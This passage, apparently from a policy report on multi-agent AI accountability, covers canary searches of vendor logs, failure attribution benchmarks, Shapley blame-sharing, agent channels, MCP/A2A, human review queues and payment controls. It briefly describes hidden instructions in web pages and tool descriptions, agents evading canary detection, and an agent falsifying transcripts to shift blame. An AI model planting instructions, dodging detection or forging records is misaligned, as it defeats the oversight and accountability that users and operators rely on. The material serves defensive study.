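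The authority can repeat the process with a new random set of canaries each time and keep only the sessions that match in every round. If the rounds are independent, the false-match rates multiply. After three rounds, about 0.3 innocent conversations would remain on average (100,000 × 0.015³). The chance of finding the scam agent's session in all three is 0.964³, or about 90%.

| Agent | Innocent matches after one round | Innocent matches after three rounds | Chance that the right session matches all three times |
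|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1,500 | 0.3 | 90% |
| Cyber | 3,600 | 4.7 | 90% |
| Web | 10,600 | 119 | 91% |

Even the conversation result is not proof. The vendor's search would find, on average, about 0.90 correct sessions and 0.34 innocent ones, so roughly a quarter of the matches would be innocent. If the authority did not know the vendor and asked five companies of the same size, their searches would return about 1.7 innocent matches on average, and only about 35% of matches would be correct. A fourth round would nearly eliminate innocent matches but lower the chance of finding the right session to 86%.

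Independence means that an innocent session that matches once is no more likely than any other to match again. This may well be false. Long conversations contain more properties of every kind, and someone with an elaborate style might match several different sets of canaries. Suppose all 1,500 matches in the first round came from 3,000 such sessions, each with a 50% chance of matching in any round. About 375 of them would match all three times, over a thousand times more than the calculation predicts. Vendors could check by searching ordinary logs with several random sets and counting the sessions that keep matching.

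Large customers create a similar problem. An agent may start a new session for each conversation, so only the account connects one round to the next. If an innocent company has 200 conversations in every window, the chance that at least one matches is about 95% in each round, and the chance of a match in all three rounds is about 86%. The vendor would have to adjust for the number of sessions on each account, or it would keep accusing its biggest customers.

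Repetition also works badly against evasion. If the vendor finds only 19.2% of conversations in each round, an agent has less than a 1% chance of matching three times. The authority could accept fewer matches, but it would have to examine more innocent people. Repetition also requires the agent to keep reading new canaries, and a scammer who has already received the money may have no reason to keep it running.

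A match is therefore best used to decide which sessions to examine. The vendor can compare a candidate session with the victim's copy of the conversation, and the same messages at the same times would be much stronger evidence than the canaries alone. But checking 1,500 candidates would mean reading many strangers' private conversations, so extra rounds protect privacy as well as improve accuracy. A random exact-text code avoids most of these problems because it is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance.

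Even the right account may not identify the person at fault, because hidden instructions on a web page may have misled the agent. If a company offers an agent to the public, the account may be the company's, in which case investigators need the company's records to find the user. The vendor may also know its customer only by a false name.

### Agents that a search cannot reach

The protocol covers only agents whose models run on a vendor's computers, because an operator who runs a model on their own machines leaves no vendor log to search. Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious operators to keep using hosted models, which are convenient and among the most capable. They cite the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These examples show that some serious attackers depend on vendors,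 but not how many do, and vendors' reports of misuse miss attacks that use no vendor.

The protocol also assumes that the vendor searches its logs faithfully, keeps sessions connected to the right accounts and does not warn the operator. It does not protect against a vendor that colludes with the operator. If some vendors refuse to take part, an authority can learn little from a failed search, because the agent may be using one of them.

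The logs may also be deleted before anyone searches them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of prompts and replies sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar standard period, with exceptions for legal duties and enforcing its usage policy. Someone who discovers a fraud two months later may therefore find that the relevant messages are gone.

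Some business customers arrange for the vendor to keep no prompts or replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for detecting misuse by these customers. Their content stays on infrastructure they control, while automated software looks for harmful patterns across related interactions. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation, unless the customer shares it. The software could in principle also search for canaries, but the announcement does not describe using it to answer requests from outsiders.

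OpenAI has to approve customers for this arrangement, which should exclude some malicious operators. A careless company could still qualify, and its agent could harm someone without leaving a conversation OpenAI can search.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to *Covered Models*, the company has since let eligible businesses use some of these models without retention while it introduces a system that can keep the data on customers' own cloud infrastructure. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud provider, so an authority would have to send its canaries to the provider, not only to Anthropic.

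### Who may authorise a search

Chocron and colleagues would let police, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure providers and other accountable organisations request searches. The vendor would confirm each requester's identity, check that it had a legitimate reason and record the request for later audit. But these organisations have different legal powers. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the US Stored Communications Act covers both prompts and replies, so police need a warrant to obtain them. OpenAI's policy is to disclose users' content to police only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

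A dating app cannot obtain a warrant, but it could send its canaries to the vendor and ask the vendor to act against the account. The app would not learn whose account it was. The vendor's action might stop the scam, but the victim would need a legal process to identify the scammer and seek compensation.

Police face a further difficulty because a canary search begins without a suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar search, of phone location data, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the building and within half an hour of the crime, before or after. The Court ruled that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

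Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, conclude that the limits on searches without a named suspect, including searches of AI prompts, remain unsettled. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory for US defence lawyers, argues that prompts deserve the same protection as search-engine queries. It also reports that the first stage of the Google search produced records for 19 devices. By comparison, a single round of meaning-based canaries could produce 1,500 innocent candidates.

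A request to identify an account is easier to justify when it relies on exact text. Pfefferkorn thinks the ChatGPT warrant was properly limited because it sought the one account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific replies. She contrasts it with a request for everyone who searched for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. OpenAI's rules require police requests to identify accounts unambiguously. A random code could meet that standard, unlike a list of 1,500 possible accounts.

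The digital-rights group EFF urges AI companies to insist on warrants and resist unlawful bulk requests. Pfefferkorn warns that such requests can multiply once a company starts to comply. Location searches like the one in Virginia grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer answer such searches. If police used canary searches as freely, vendors would have a similar reason to stop keeping the logs.

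## Finding which agent in a team caused a failure

Failure attribution uses a transcript of what a team of agents did to try to identify which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step. A step is usually one turn by one agent. Suppose a traveller asks a team for a flight on 12 June and receives a ticket for 13 June. One agent chose the flight, another checked it and a third paid, so knowing whose agents were involved does not show what went wrong. Developers use failure attribution to decide what to repair. A company may also need it to learn whose software caused a customer's loss.

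### Two definitions of the responsible step

Researchers define the responsible step in different ways. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps gone right. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the task counts as recoverable until that agent misses it.

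The two definitions blame different agents for the wrong ticket.

| Step | What happens | Can the team still avoid the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flight agent picks 13 June instead of 12 June | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 2 | The checker approves the flight | No, because the payment agent buys whatever the checker approves |
| 3 | The payment agent buys a non-refundable ticket | No |

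The flight agent made the earliest decisive error, since the right date at step 1 would have led to the right ticket. But failure became inevitable only when the checker approved the flight, so under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker is responsible. This result depends on how the team works. If the payment agent could also see the traveller's request and refuse to pay, the team could have recovered until step 3, and the payment agent would be responsible.

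Each answer is useful for a different repair. A developer who wants fewer wrong dates should work on the flight agent, while one who wants to stop mistakes from reaching customers should work on the checker.

An agent's decisive error often comes several steps before the failure becomes unrecoverable or visible. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, and half the runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. The study covered single agents rather than teams, and "unrecoverable" means that the agent did not recover, even if recovery might have been possible.

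### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed automated failure attribution as a research problem in May 2025 and built a dataset for it called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer questions using tools such as web browsers. An algorithm assembled all but one of the teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

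The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step. The model read the whole transcript at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the transcript contained the mistake. Reading the whole transcript at once was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while the best method for finding the step, reading step by step, was right only 14.2% of the time.

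All three methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. For the one hand-designed team, each method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it does not help a traveller who wants to know what went wrong with one booking.

### Results in 2026

Newer models and methods have improved on these results, especially for finding the step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models using only prompts. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, give the model a shorter, better organised transcript. Their method works backwards from the final result, tracing instructions and repeated details from one agent to another. For the wrong ticket, it might trace "13 June" from the purchase back to the flight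 agent's choice. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, instead trained a specialised model on labelled failures.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder with 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. In one, a travel-planning team recorded a hotel's nightly price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected another part of the budget but missed this mistake. The researchers' method, RCTA, picks out suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions to see whether an agent introduced an error or followed a faulty instruction.

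| Failures | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole transcript at once | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team only | Claude Opus 5, prompting alone | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |
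| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| LongRCA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol with RCTA | 64.5% | 30.0% |

The rows are not all comparable. Sonnet 5.5 had the correct answer to each task, whereas the 2025 figures average tests with and without it. The Opus 5 result appears to rest on only 28 transcripts, so each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points. ASCon's score shows how much training can help, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no such training, found the right step in 32.7% of the same failures. On LongRCA, always naming the agent role most often responsible in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time, which makes scores just above 50% less impressive.

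The labels are also open to dispute. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA failure, they named the same agent in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, they chose steps more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed the cases that stayed unclear, but some of the methods' answers that were marked wrong may still be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, so a method should return a set of plausible steps with a reason for each.

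Some models may contain more information about the failure than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open-weight models. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled failures. But when the researchers altered the model so that its internal signals had more influence on its answer, accuracy still rose to 30.2%.

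This level of accuracy is more useful for repairs than for penalties. A developer can treat the answer as a suggestion, change the suspected agent and see whether the team improves. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method leads to successful repairs, however. An operator facing a fine would be harmed much more by a wrong answer, and even with CoLFA, Sonnet 5.5 named the wrong agent in about three of every ten Who&When failures.

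### What fuller records and reruns add

The Who&When transcripts contain the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. They therefore collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's inputs and the team's configuration. They used GPT-4o to compare attribution with and without this extra information.

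| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |

In the flight example, the checker looks careless because it output "approved". A full record might show that the checker received the flight details but not the traveller's request, so it could not have noticed the wrong date. The fault would then lie with whoever designed the team or passed on the incomplete message.

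Some errors are hard to find even with full records. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, GPT-4o found the step that caused the failure in 52% of failures that began late in the task but only 8% of those that began early. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

An investigator can also rerun the team to test a suspicion. Chen and colleagues had a model propose up to three suspect steps, then reran the task from each one with guidance to avoid the mistake. Checking the next three steps for improvement raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. Because the reruns stopped before the task was finished, they show whether the agents' immediate behaviour improved but not whether the team would have succeeded.

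Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reruns the task many times from each step without correcting anything and measures how often it still fails. Rerunning from an early, harmless step gives every later agent another chance, so the harmless step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step from which a rerun still clearly changes the failure rate. If the checker usually catches wrong dates, this would be the checker's step, since rerunning the payment alone would not help. Shah validated the method on artificial examples with known causes. The method does not cover tools with real effects, so an investigator would need a simulated airline to avoid buying more tickets.

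Developers who control the whole team can keep full records and rerun the team. When the flight agent and the checker belong to different companies, each company may see only the outputs of the other's agent. If the companies dispute which agent caused a failure, attribution is likely to be less accurate than it would be with full records of both agents.

### Failures without a single culprit

Both definitions assume that a single step caused the failure, but two errors may each be enough to cause it. Suppose the flight agent picks the wrong date and a booking agent later enters the wrong passenger name. Correcting only one error would still leave the traveller unable to fly on 12 June. *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error by correcting one step and rerunning the team from there. If the booking agent repeats its mistake in the rerun, neither correction prevents the failure, so neither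 error counts as decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition assumes that the steps after a correction go right, so only the flight agent counts as responsible. A developer relying on either result could miss a necessary repair.

Harm can also arise without any faulty step. Suppose a traveller has £1,000 to spend, and three agents separately choose a flight for £450, a hotel for £400 and a car for £250. Each price is reasonable, but the trip costs £1,100. Any of the agents could have kept it within budget by spending £100 less. If blame goes to the earliest step that could have been changed to prevent the failure, the flight agent would be blamed only because it chose first.

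Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation" and conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. The practical fix would be to give one agent the total budget and the authority to reject a choice. The earlier example of ten agents overloading a shared service presents the same difficulty, except that no single refusal would prevent the overload.

Other failures could be traced to a cause if the right records had been kept. Each agent may store only its own part of the history, and several agents may act through one shared account. Reid and colleagues recommend logging agents' actions, messages to each other and intermediate results, with a separate ID for each agent instance.

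False records are more dangerous than missing ones because they can point to an innocent agent. If the payment agent invents a message from the checker approving the flight, a method that relies on the transcript will wrongly attribute the failure to the checker. The altered transcripts from the Hugging Face attack show that this is a practical concern. The benchmarks use researchers' own runs of ordinary tasks, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well the methods withstand deliberate falsification.

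Chen and colleagues collected their records with software that sat between the agents and the language model and copied every request and response. This offers some protection against tampering. An agent could still lie in a message, but it could not alter the copy unless it gained access to that software. Companies whose agents work together would also need a reason to trust each other's copies, such as a third party holding them.

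### Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

An investigator can divide responsibility among the agents instead of choosing one culprit. The Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory, divides a result among participants according to how much each one changes it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies it to teams of language models by treating each agent as a player in a game.

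For a failure, imagine a team made up entirely of competent replacements. The investigator puts the real agents back one at a time and notes how much each one adds to the expected loss. An agent's effect can depend on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Agent *i*'s share is

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

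Here *n* is the number of agents, and the sum covers every group *S* that does not include agent *i*. *v*(*S*) is the team's expected loss if the agents in *S* behaved as they did and competent replacements did the other jobs. The part in the first brackets is the proportion of orderings of the agents in which exactly those in *S* come before agent *i*.

Suppose the wrong ticket cost £300. A competent flight agent would always choose the right date, and a competent checker would miss 20% of wrong dates.

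| Real agents in the team | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | £0 |
| Flight agent only | £60 |
| Checker only | £0 |
| Both | £300 |

The flight agent adds £60 if it enters the team first and £300 if it enters after the checker, so its share is (£60 + £300) ÷ 2 = £180. The checker adds nothing if it enters first and £240 if it enters after the flight agent, so its share is £120. The two shares add up to the full £300. The payment agent's share is zero, because a competent replacement would also have bought the approved ticket.

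These shares depend on what counts as competent, which someone has to decide before the calculation can begin. If a competent checker would miss half of all wrong dates, the expected loss with the real flight agent and a competent checker would rise to £150. The flight agent's share would become £225 and the checker's £75, even though neither agent had behaved differently.

The method also assumes that one number can describe the harm and investigators can estimate the loss for teams that never existed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such methods measure how the result changes in altered versions of the system, rather than each agent's contribution to the actual run. For instance, a replacement checker might have asked a question that changed every later step.

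Equal shares don't show how many errors must be corrected to prevent a loss. If two agents' errors lead to a £300 loss, each agent's share is £150 whether either error alone would have caused the whole loss or both were needed. Preventing the loss requires correcting both errors in the first case but only one in the second. An investigator therefore needs the table of expected losses as well as the final shares.

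Shah uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among steps. In an artificial failure that required errors at two steps, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing. The total was close to the known answer of 0.91. Testing one step at a time overstated the combined effect, because each error seemed to cause the whole failure when the other was already present.

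The calculation takes much more computing as teams grow. Two agents form four possible groups, including the empty one, but 20 agents form more than a million. Because an agent may act differently each time, investigators may have to run each group repeatedly. Shah reduces the work by sampling orders at random, which makes the shares less precise. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that published experiments with earlier methods of this kind had not gone beyond about 1,000 agents, and proposes a different form of the calculation for much larger populations.

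### Causal contribution, blame and legal responsibility

A share of £180 measures how much the flight agent contributed to the loss under the chosen assumptions, not whether it did anything wrong. If the traveller's calendar contained the wrong date, for example, the flight agent passed on the error but followed its instructions correctly.

Blame requires a standard for what the agent should have done with the information it had. LongRCA partly distinguishes blame from the origin of an error by labelling the responsible role separately from the step that introduced the error, so the two can belong to different agents. When an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, LongRCA's rules place the error in the instruction. This is sensible for finding where a mistake began, but some agents should question their instructions. For example, an agent that transfers a customer's savings to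 a stranger should still be blamed even if another agent told it to.

Legal responsibility falls on people and companies, and need not match the calculated shares. One company may have built both the flight agent and the checker, or an operator may have connected two sound products without giving the checker the traveller's request. When dividing liability, courts may also consider contracts and who could have prevented the loss, and a transcript may not show either.

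Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for the system, for instance by assigning duties to system owners or to the people who approve its actions. The travel company could then refund the traveller before an investigator had determined whether the flight agent or the checker caused the failure. The company would still want to know which agent to repair, and might need evidence to recover the money from a supplier.

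## Channels, review and binding agreements between agents

Attribution mostly helps after something has gone wrong. Controls on how agents deal with services and with each other can prevent some problems. A website can give agents a separate channel, an operator can hold risky actions for review, and a third party can take a deposit from each side before two agents make a deal. Banks and card companies can also refuse a payment, whatever the agents have agreed.

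### Separate channels for agents

An agent channel separates agents' requests to a service from other requests. A travel site, for example, could receive agents' bookings through a dedicated software interface or from a reserved range of internet addresses, and apply different rules to them. Chan and colleagues compare this to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts what unfamiliar devices can do.

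The separation is most useful in an emergency. If malicious instructions are spreading from agent to agent, the site can close the agent channel while people continue to book. At other times, the site can require an agent ID on that channel or make an agent's mistaken booking easier to cancel. An interface built for agents also gives attackers fewer places to hide instructions than a web page does, although an ordinary text field can still contain them.

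The channel has no effect on agents that avoid it. Chan and colleagues expected agents to use such channels because agents in early 2025 struggled with websites designed for people, but warned that this might soon change. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that capable agents were increasingly solving the puzzles meant to keep software out.

A site can offer agents other reasons to use the channel. For example, it might allow 1,000 searches a minute there but only ten on its ordinary pages. An agent comparing hundreds of hotels would gain by switching, while a scam agent that makes few requests and wants to pass as a person would not. Closing the channel would therefore stop most legitimate agents and miss some dangerous ones. Missing those agents matters less in an outbreak of malicious instructions, when many of the infected agents may belong to honest operators and so be using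 the channel.

### MCP and A2A in late 2026

Communication protocols set the format of agents' messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to other agents. According to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), MCP has become the standard way to connect agents to outside tools since Anthropic released it in November 2024. The MCP project's announcement of its July update (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

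When an agent searches a shop's catalogue through MCP, its software sends a request containing the name of the search tool and the search terms. Since the July update, the tool's name also appears in a label outside the main message. A gateway, which is software between the agent and the shop, can therefore allow searches and block purchases without reading every message in full.

The shop's server normally runs the tool and returns the result, but it can first ask for something, such as the user's confirmation. The agent's software collects the answer and resends the request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, says this will let its tools check with the user before running a command that would delete data. But the answer arrives through the agent's software, so the server needs other evidence that a person gave it.

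Each request also includes the name of the application that sent it. The application supplies this name itself, so services need separate credentials to control access. The July update tightened the rules for these credentials, for example by preventing software from reusing those from one authorisation server at another.

MCP does not make tools trustworthy. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues in which malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions were highly effective against agents. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. This rise suggests that people may be producing tools faster than anyone can inspect them, though AI authorship does not in itself make a tool unsafe. Publishers can sign their tools so that agents can detect tampering, but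 a signature cannot show that the original tool was safe. Agents should therefore still treat a signed tool's output as information rather than instructions.

In A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A travel agent might read an airline agent's card, send it a request for flights and receive a list. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, with signed cards that help agents verify each other's identity. By then A2A was part of the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

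The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. WeChat is adopting it so that phone assistants can start messages and calls. The foundation promotes A2A, and its examples show that the protocol works within large platforms, but not how often agents use it with unfamiliar agents.

A signed card is not permission to act. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, points out that operators must still check credentials, decide which cards to trust and restrict which agents their own agents can reach.

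Agents can also misunderstand each other in a shared format. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent, in ordinary prose, for a trip to Sydney without specifying the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have exposed the gaps. But two companies may interpret a field called "deadline" differently, for example as the day goods leave the warehouse or the day they arrive. The form would still look complete, so the companies also need to agree what its terms mean.

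Any channel that carries useful messages can also carry attacks. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read.

### Oversight layers and the people behind them

An oversight layer checks an agent's actions and lets someone step in. The agent proposes an action, such as paying an invoice, and a monitor decides whether to flag it. A reviewer can then approve the action, reject it or give the agent more information. The layer also records these decisions.

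If a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 50 actions a day, and the monitor flags 1% of those 50,000 actions, reviewers receive 500 flags a day. At three minutes each, those flags take 25 hours to review. Someone who reviews for six hours a day can handle 120 flags, so the company needs at least five reviewers.

Most of the 500 flags may be false alarms. Suppose 20 of the day's 50,000 actions are harmful and the monitor flags 18 of them. The other 482 flagged actions are harmless, so a reviewer who approved every flagged action would be right 96% of the time while letting all 18 harmful ones through. Reviewers can tire of repeated requests just as users do. At 30 seconds a flag, one person could clear the queue in just over four hours, and the records would still show 500 completed reviews.

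Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When flags exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A company can also plant known mistakes in the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent or withdraw its access, because otherwise they may notice a problem without being able to act on it.

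Automated reviewers can take over much of the reviewing. If one correctly settled 90% of the flags in the example, people would have 50 left, which would take two and a half hours. If 16 of the 18 harmful actions were among those 50, nearly a third of the remaining flags would be real problems, which should make it easier for people to stay alert.

An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent and so approve actions it should block. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Building the reviewer on a different model may help, and so may sending irreversible actions to a person whatever the reviewer decides.

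Review also costs money. At £30 an hour, the 25 hours cost £750 a day, or 1.5p per agent action. Suppose the reviews prevent £1,000 of harm a day, £400 to the operator and £600 to other people. The reviews prevent more harm than they cost, but the operator would save money by cancelling them. It may also choose a cheaper automated reviewer that misses more.

Chan and colleagues expect some demand for oversight layers because the layers make agents easier to use, but doubt that the market will provide enough. They compare AI companies to social media companies, which have not given users detailed control over their feeds, perhaps because some controls would reduce revenue. An AI company that earns money from agents' purchases might hesitate to let users restrict them.

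### Deposits that make agreements binding

Agents can fail to cooperate even when both sides would benefit, because neither can trust the other's promise. A commitment device attaches a penalty to breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Suppose two companies' agents agree to exchange sales data. Accurate data costs 5 to prepare and is worth 15 to the company that receives it. Either agent can cheat by sending made-up figures, which cost nothing to prepare and are worthless. The table shows what one company gains.

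| | The other side cooperates | The other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | −5 |
| **Cheat** | 15 | 0 |

An agent does better by cheating whatever the other agent does, because it gets 15 instead of 10 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −5 if the other cheats. Two agents that each serve their own company will therefore both cheat and get 0, although both would have gotten 10 by cooperating.

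Suppose each company leaves a deposit *D* with a third party, which keeps the deposit of any company that cheats. Cheating now yields 15 − *D* against a cooperator and −*D* against another cheater. Cooperating is better in the first case if 10 > 15 − *D*, and in the second if −5 > −*D*. Both conditions hold when *D* is greater than 5, so each company then does better to cooperate whatever the other does.

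The third party could instead pay a forfeited deposit to the cheated company. The threshold would still be 5, and a deposit of 6 would more than cover that company's loss.

These figures are based on the assumption that the third party can always prove cheating. If it proves cheating with probability *p*, an agent that cheats expects to lose only *pD*, so the deposit *D* must exceed 5 ÷ *p*.

| Chance of proving that a party cheated | Deposit must exceed |
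|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 10% | 50 |

If proof is rare, the deposit becomes impractical. Few companies would tie up 50 to gain 10.

Wrongly blaming honest companies is also costly. If the third party takes an honest company's deposit with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*D* > 5. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 10%, the deposit must exceed 12.5, and an honest company loses on average at least 1.25 of its gain of 10. If honest companies are as likely as cheats to lose their deposits, no deposit is large enough to deter cheating.

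Enforcement therefore depends on attribution. The third party needs to know which side broke the agreement, though it may not need that side's legal name because it already holds the money. Current methods for finding faults from transcripts are too unreliable for this.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the agents' deposits and release them automatically. Each agent can read the program before agreeing to it. But the program can act only on information it receives. It can check whether a payment on the same blockchain arrived, but not whether the sales data is accurate. Someone else has to judge that, such as a human arbitrator, who is slower but can examine the evidence.

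A deposit also works only if people are willing to join the scheme. An assurance contract can help, because it takes effect only if enough people sign, just as some crowdfunding projects take backers' money only after reaching their target. The ten users whose agents overloaded a shared service could each promise to forfeit more than 0.8 for sending an extra request, on condition that all ten sign, so nobody would run the risk of being the only one to hold back. Enforcement would be easy because the service can record which account sent each request.

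A deposit does not prevent mistakes. An agent that misunderstands its user may commit money to something the user never wanted, and the deposit will then help enforce the mistake.

### Payment systems as a point of restriction

Payment companies can stop a purchase even if the agent has ignored its instructions, but only if they know what the user agreed to. Kaushik, of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, explains that payment systems were built on the assumption that a person is present at the checkout. They offer little support for recording permission someone has given to a software agent.

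The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this permission in signed documents called mandates. agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), an unofficial guide, describes how they work. An open checkout mandate sets out what the user wants and any limits, such as a blue shirt for less than $30. Once the agent and the shop agree on a specific order, a closed checkout mandate records authorisation for it. A separate payment mandate authorises the payment. A shop or bank that requires these mandates can refuse an order without them.

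The latest version of AP2 also lets an agent pay while the user is absent. Google, which developed the protocol, gives the example of buying tickets the moment they go on sale, on instructions the user approved earlier. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group will review and develop it. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes a compatible system from Mastercard that keeps a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorised.

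A signed mandate shows what the user approved, but its wording may not capture what the user meant. The AP2 documentation lists this as one of the problems with agent payments, along with the question of who is responsible for a mistaken purchase.

Spending limits are simpler to enforce, but as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out, an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still buy something it had no authority to buy. For example, a £500 limit would not stop an agent sent to buy printer paper from buying £300 headphones. Financial technology companies are developing cards that work for only one transaction or have a recurring budget, which at least limit the loss.

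A limit can also change while an agent is negotiating. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this. A waiting period before the deal became final would have given the company time to cancel.

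Freezing an account stops all further payments from it, whether the agent using it is faulty, hijacked or malicious. Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures for freezing accounts associated with rogue agents, along with limits on the kinds of transaction agents can make. The bank must identify the right account to freeze, and if several agents share that account, the freeze also blocks payments from those that are working properly.

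Agents may also use cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity check and make payments hard to reverse. Hadfield and colleagues propose training agents not to use cryptocurrency without explicit human instruction. That would rely on alignment to make up for safeguards the payment system lacks, and malicious operators could still get around it.

Regulators have begun to set terms for these payments. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is planning rules on agents' identity, authority and accountability. In November, the FCA published guidance for companies that offer agents in financial services. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. Companies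 offering such agents must work out which of these activities require FCA authorisation.

### Who can apply each control

Reid and colleagues' framework for the Australian government sorts controls by who can apply them. In a shared marketplace, the agreement between organisations can impose duties on all members, and whoever runs the shared infrastructure can build rules into it. The table lists the main risks that arise between organisations and some of the controls.

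| Risk | Each organisation | Agreement between members | Shared infrastructure |
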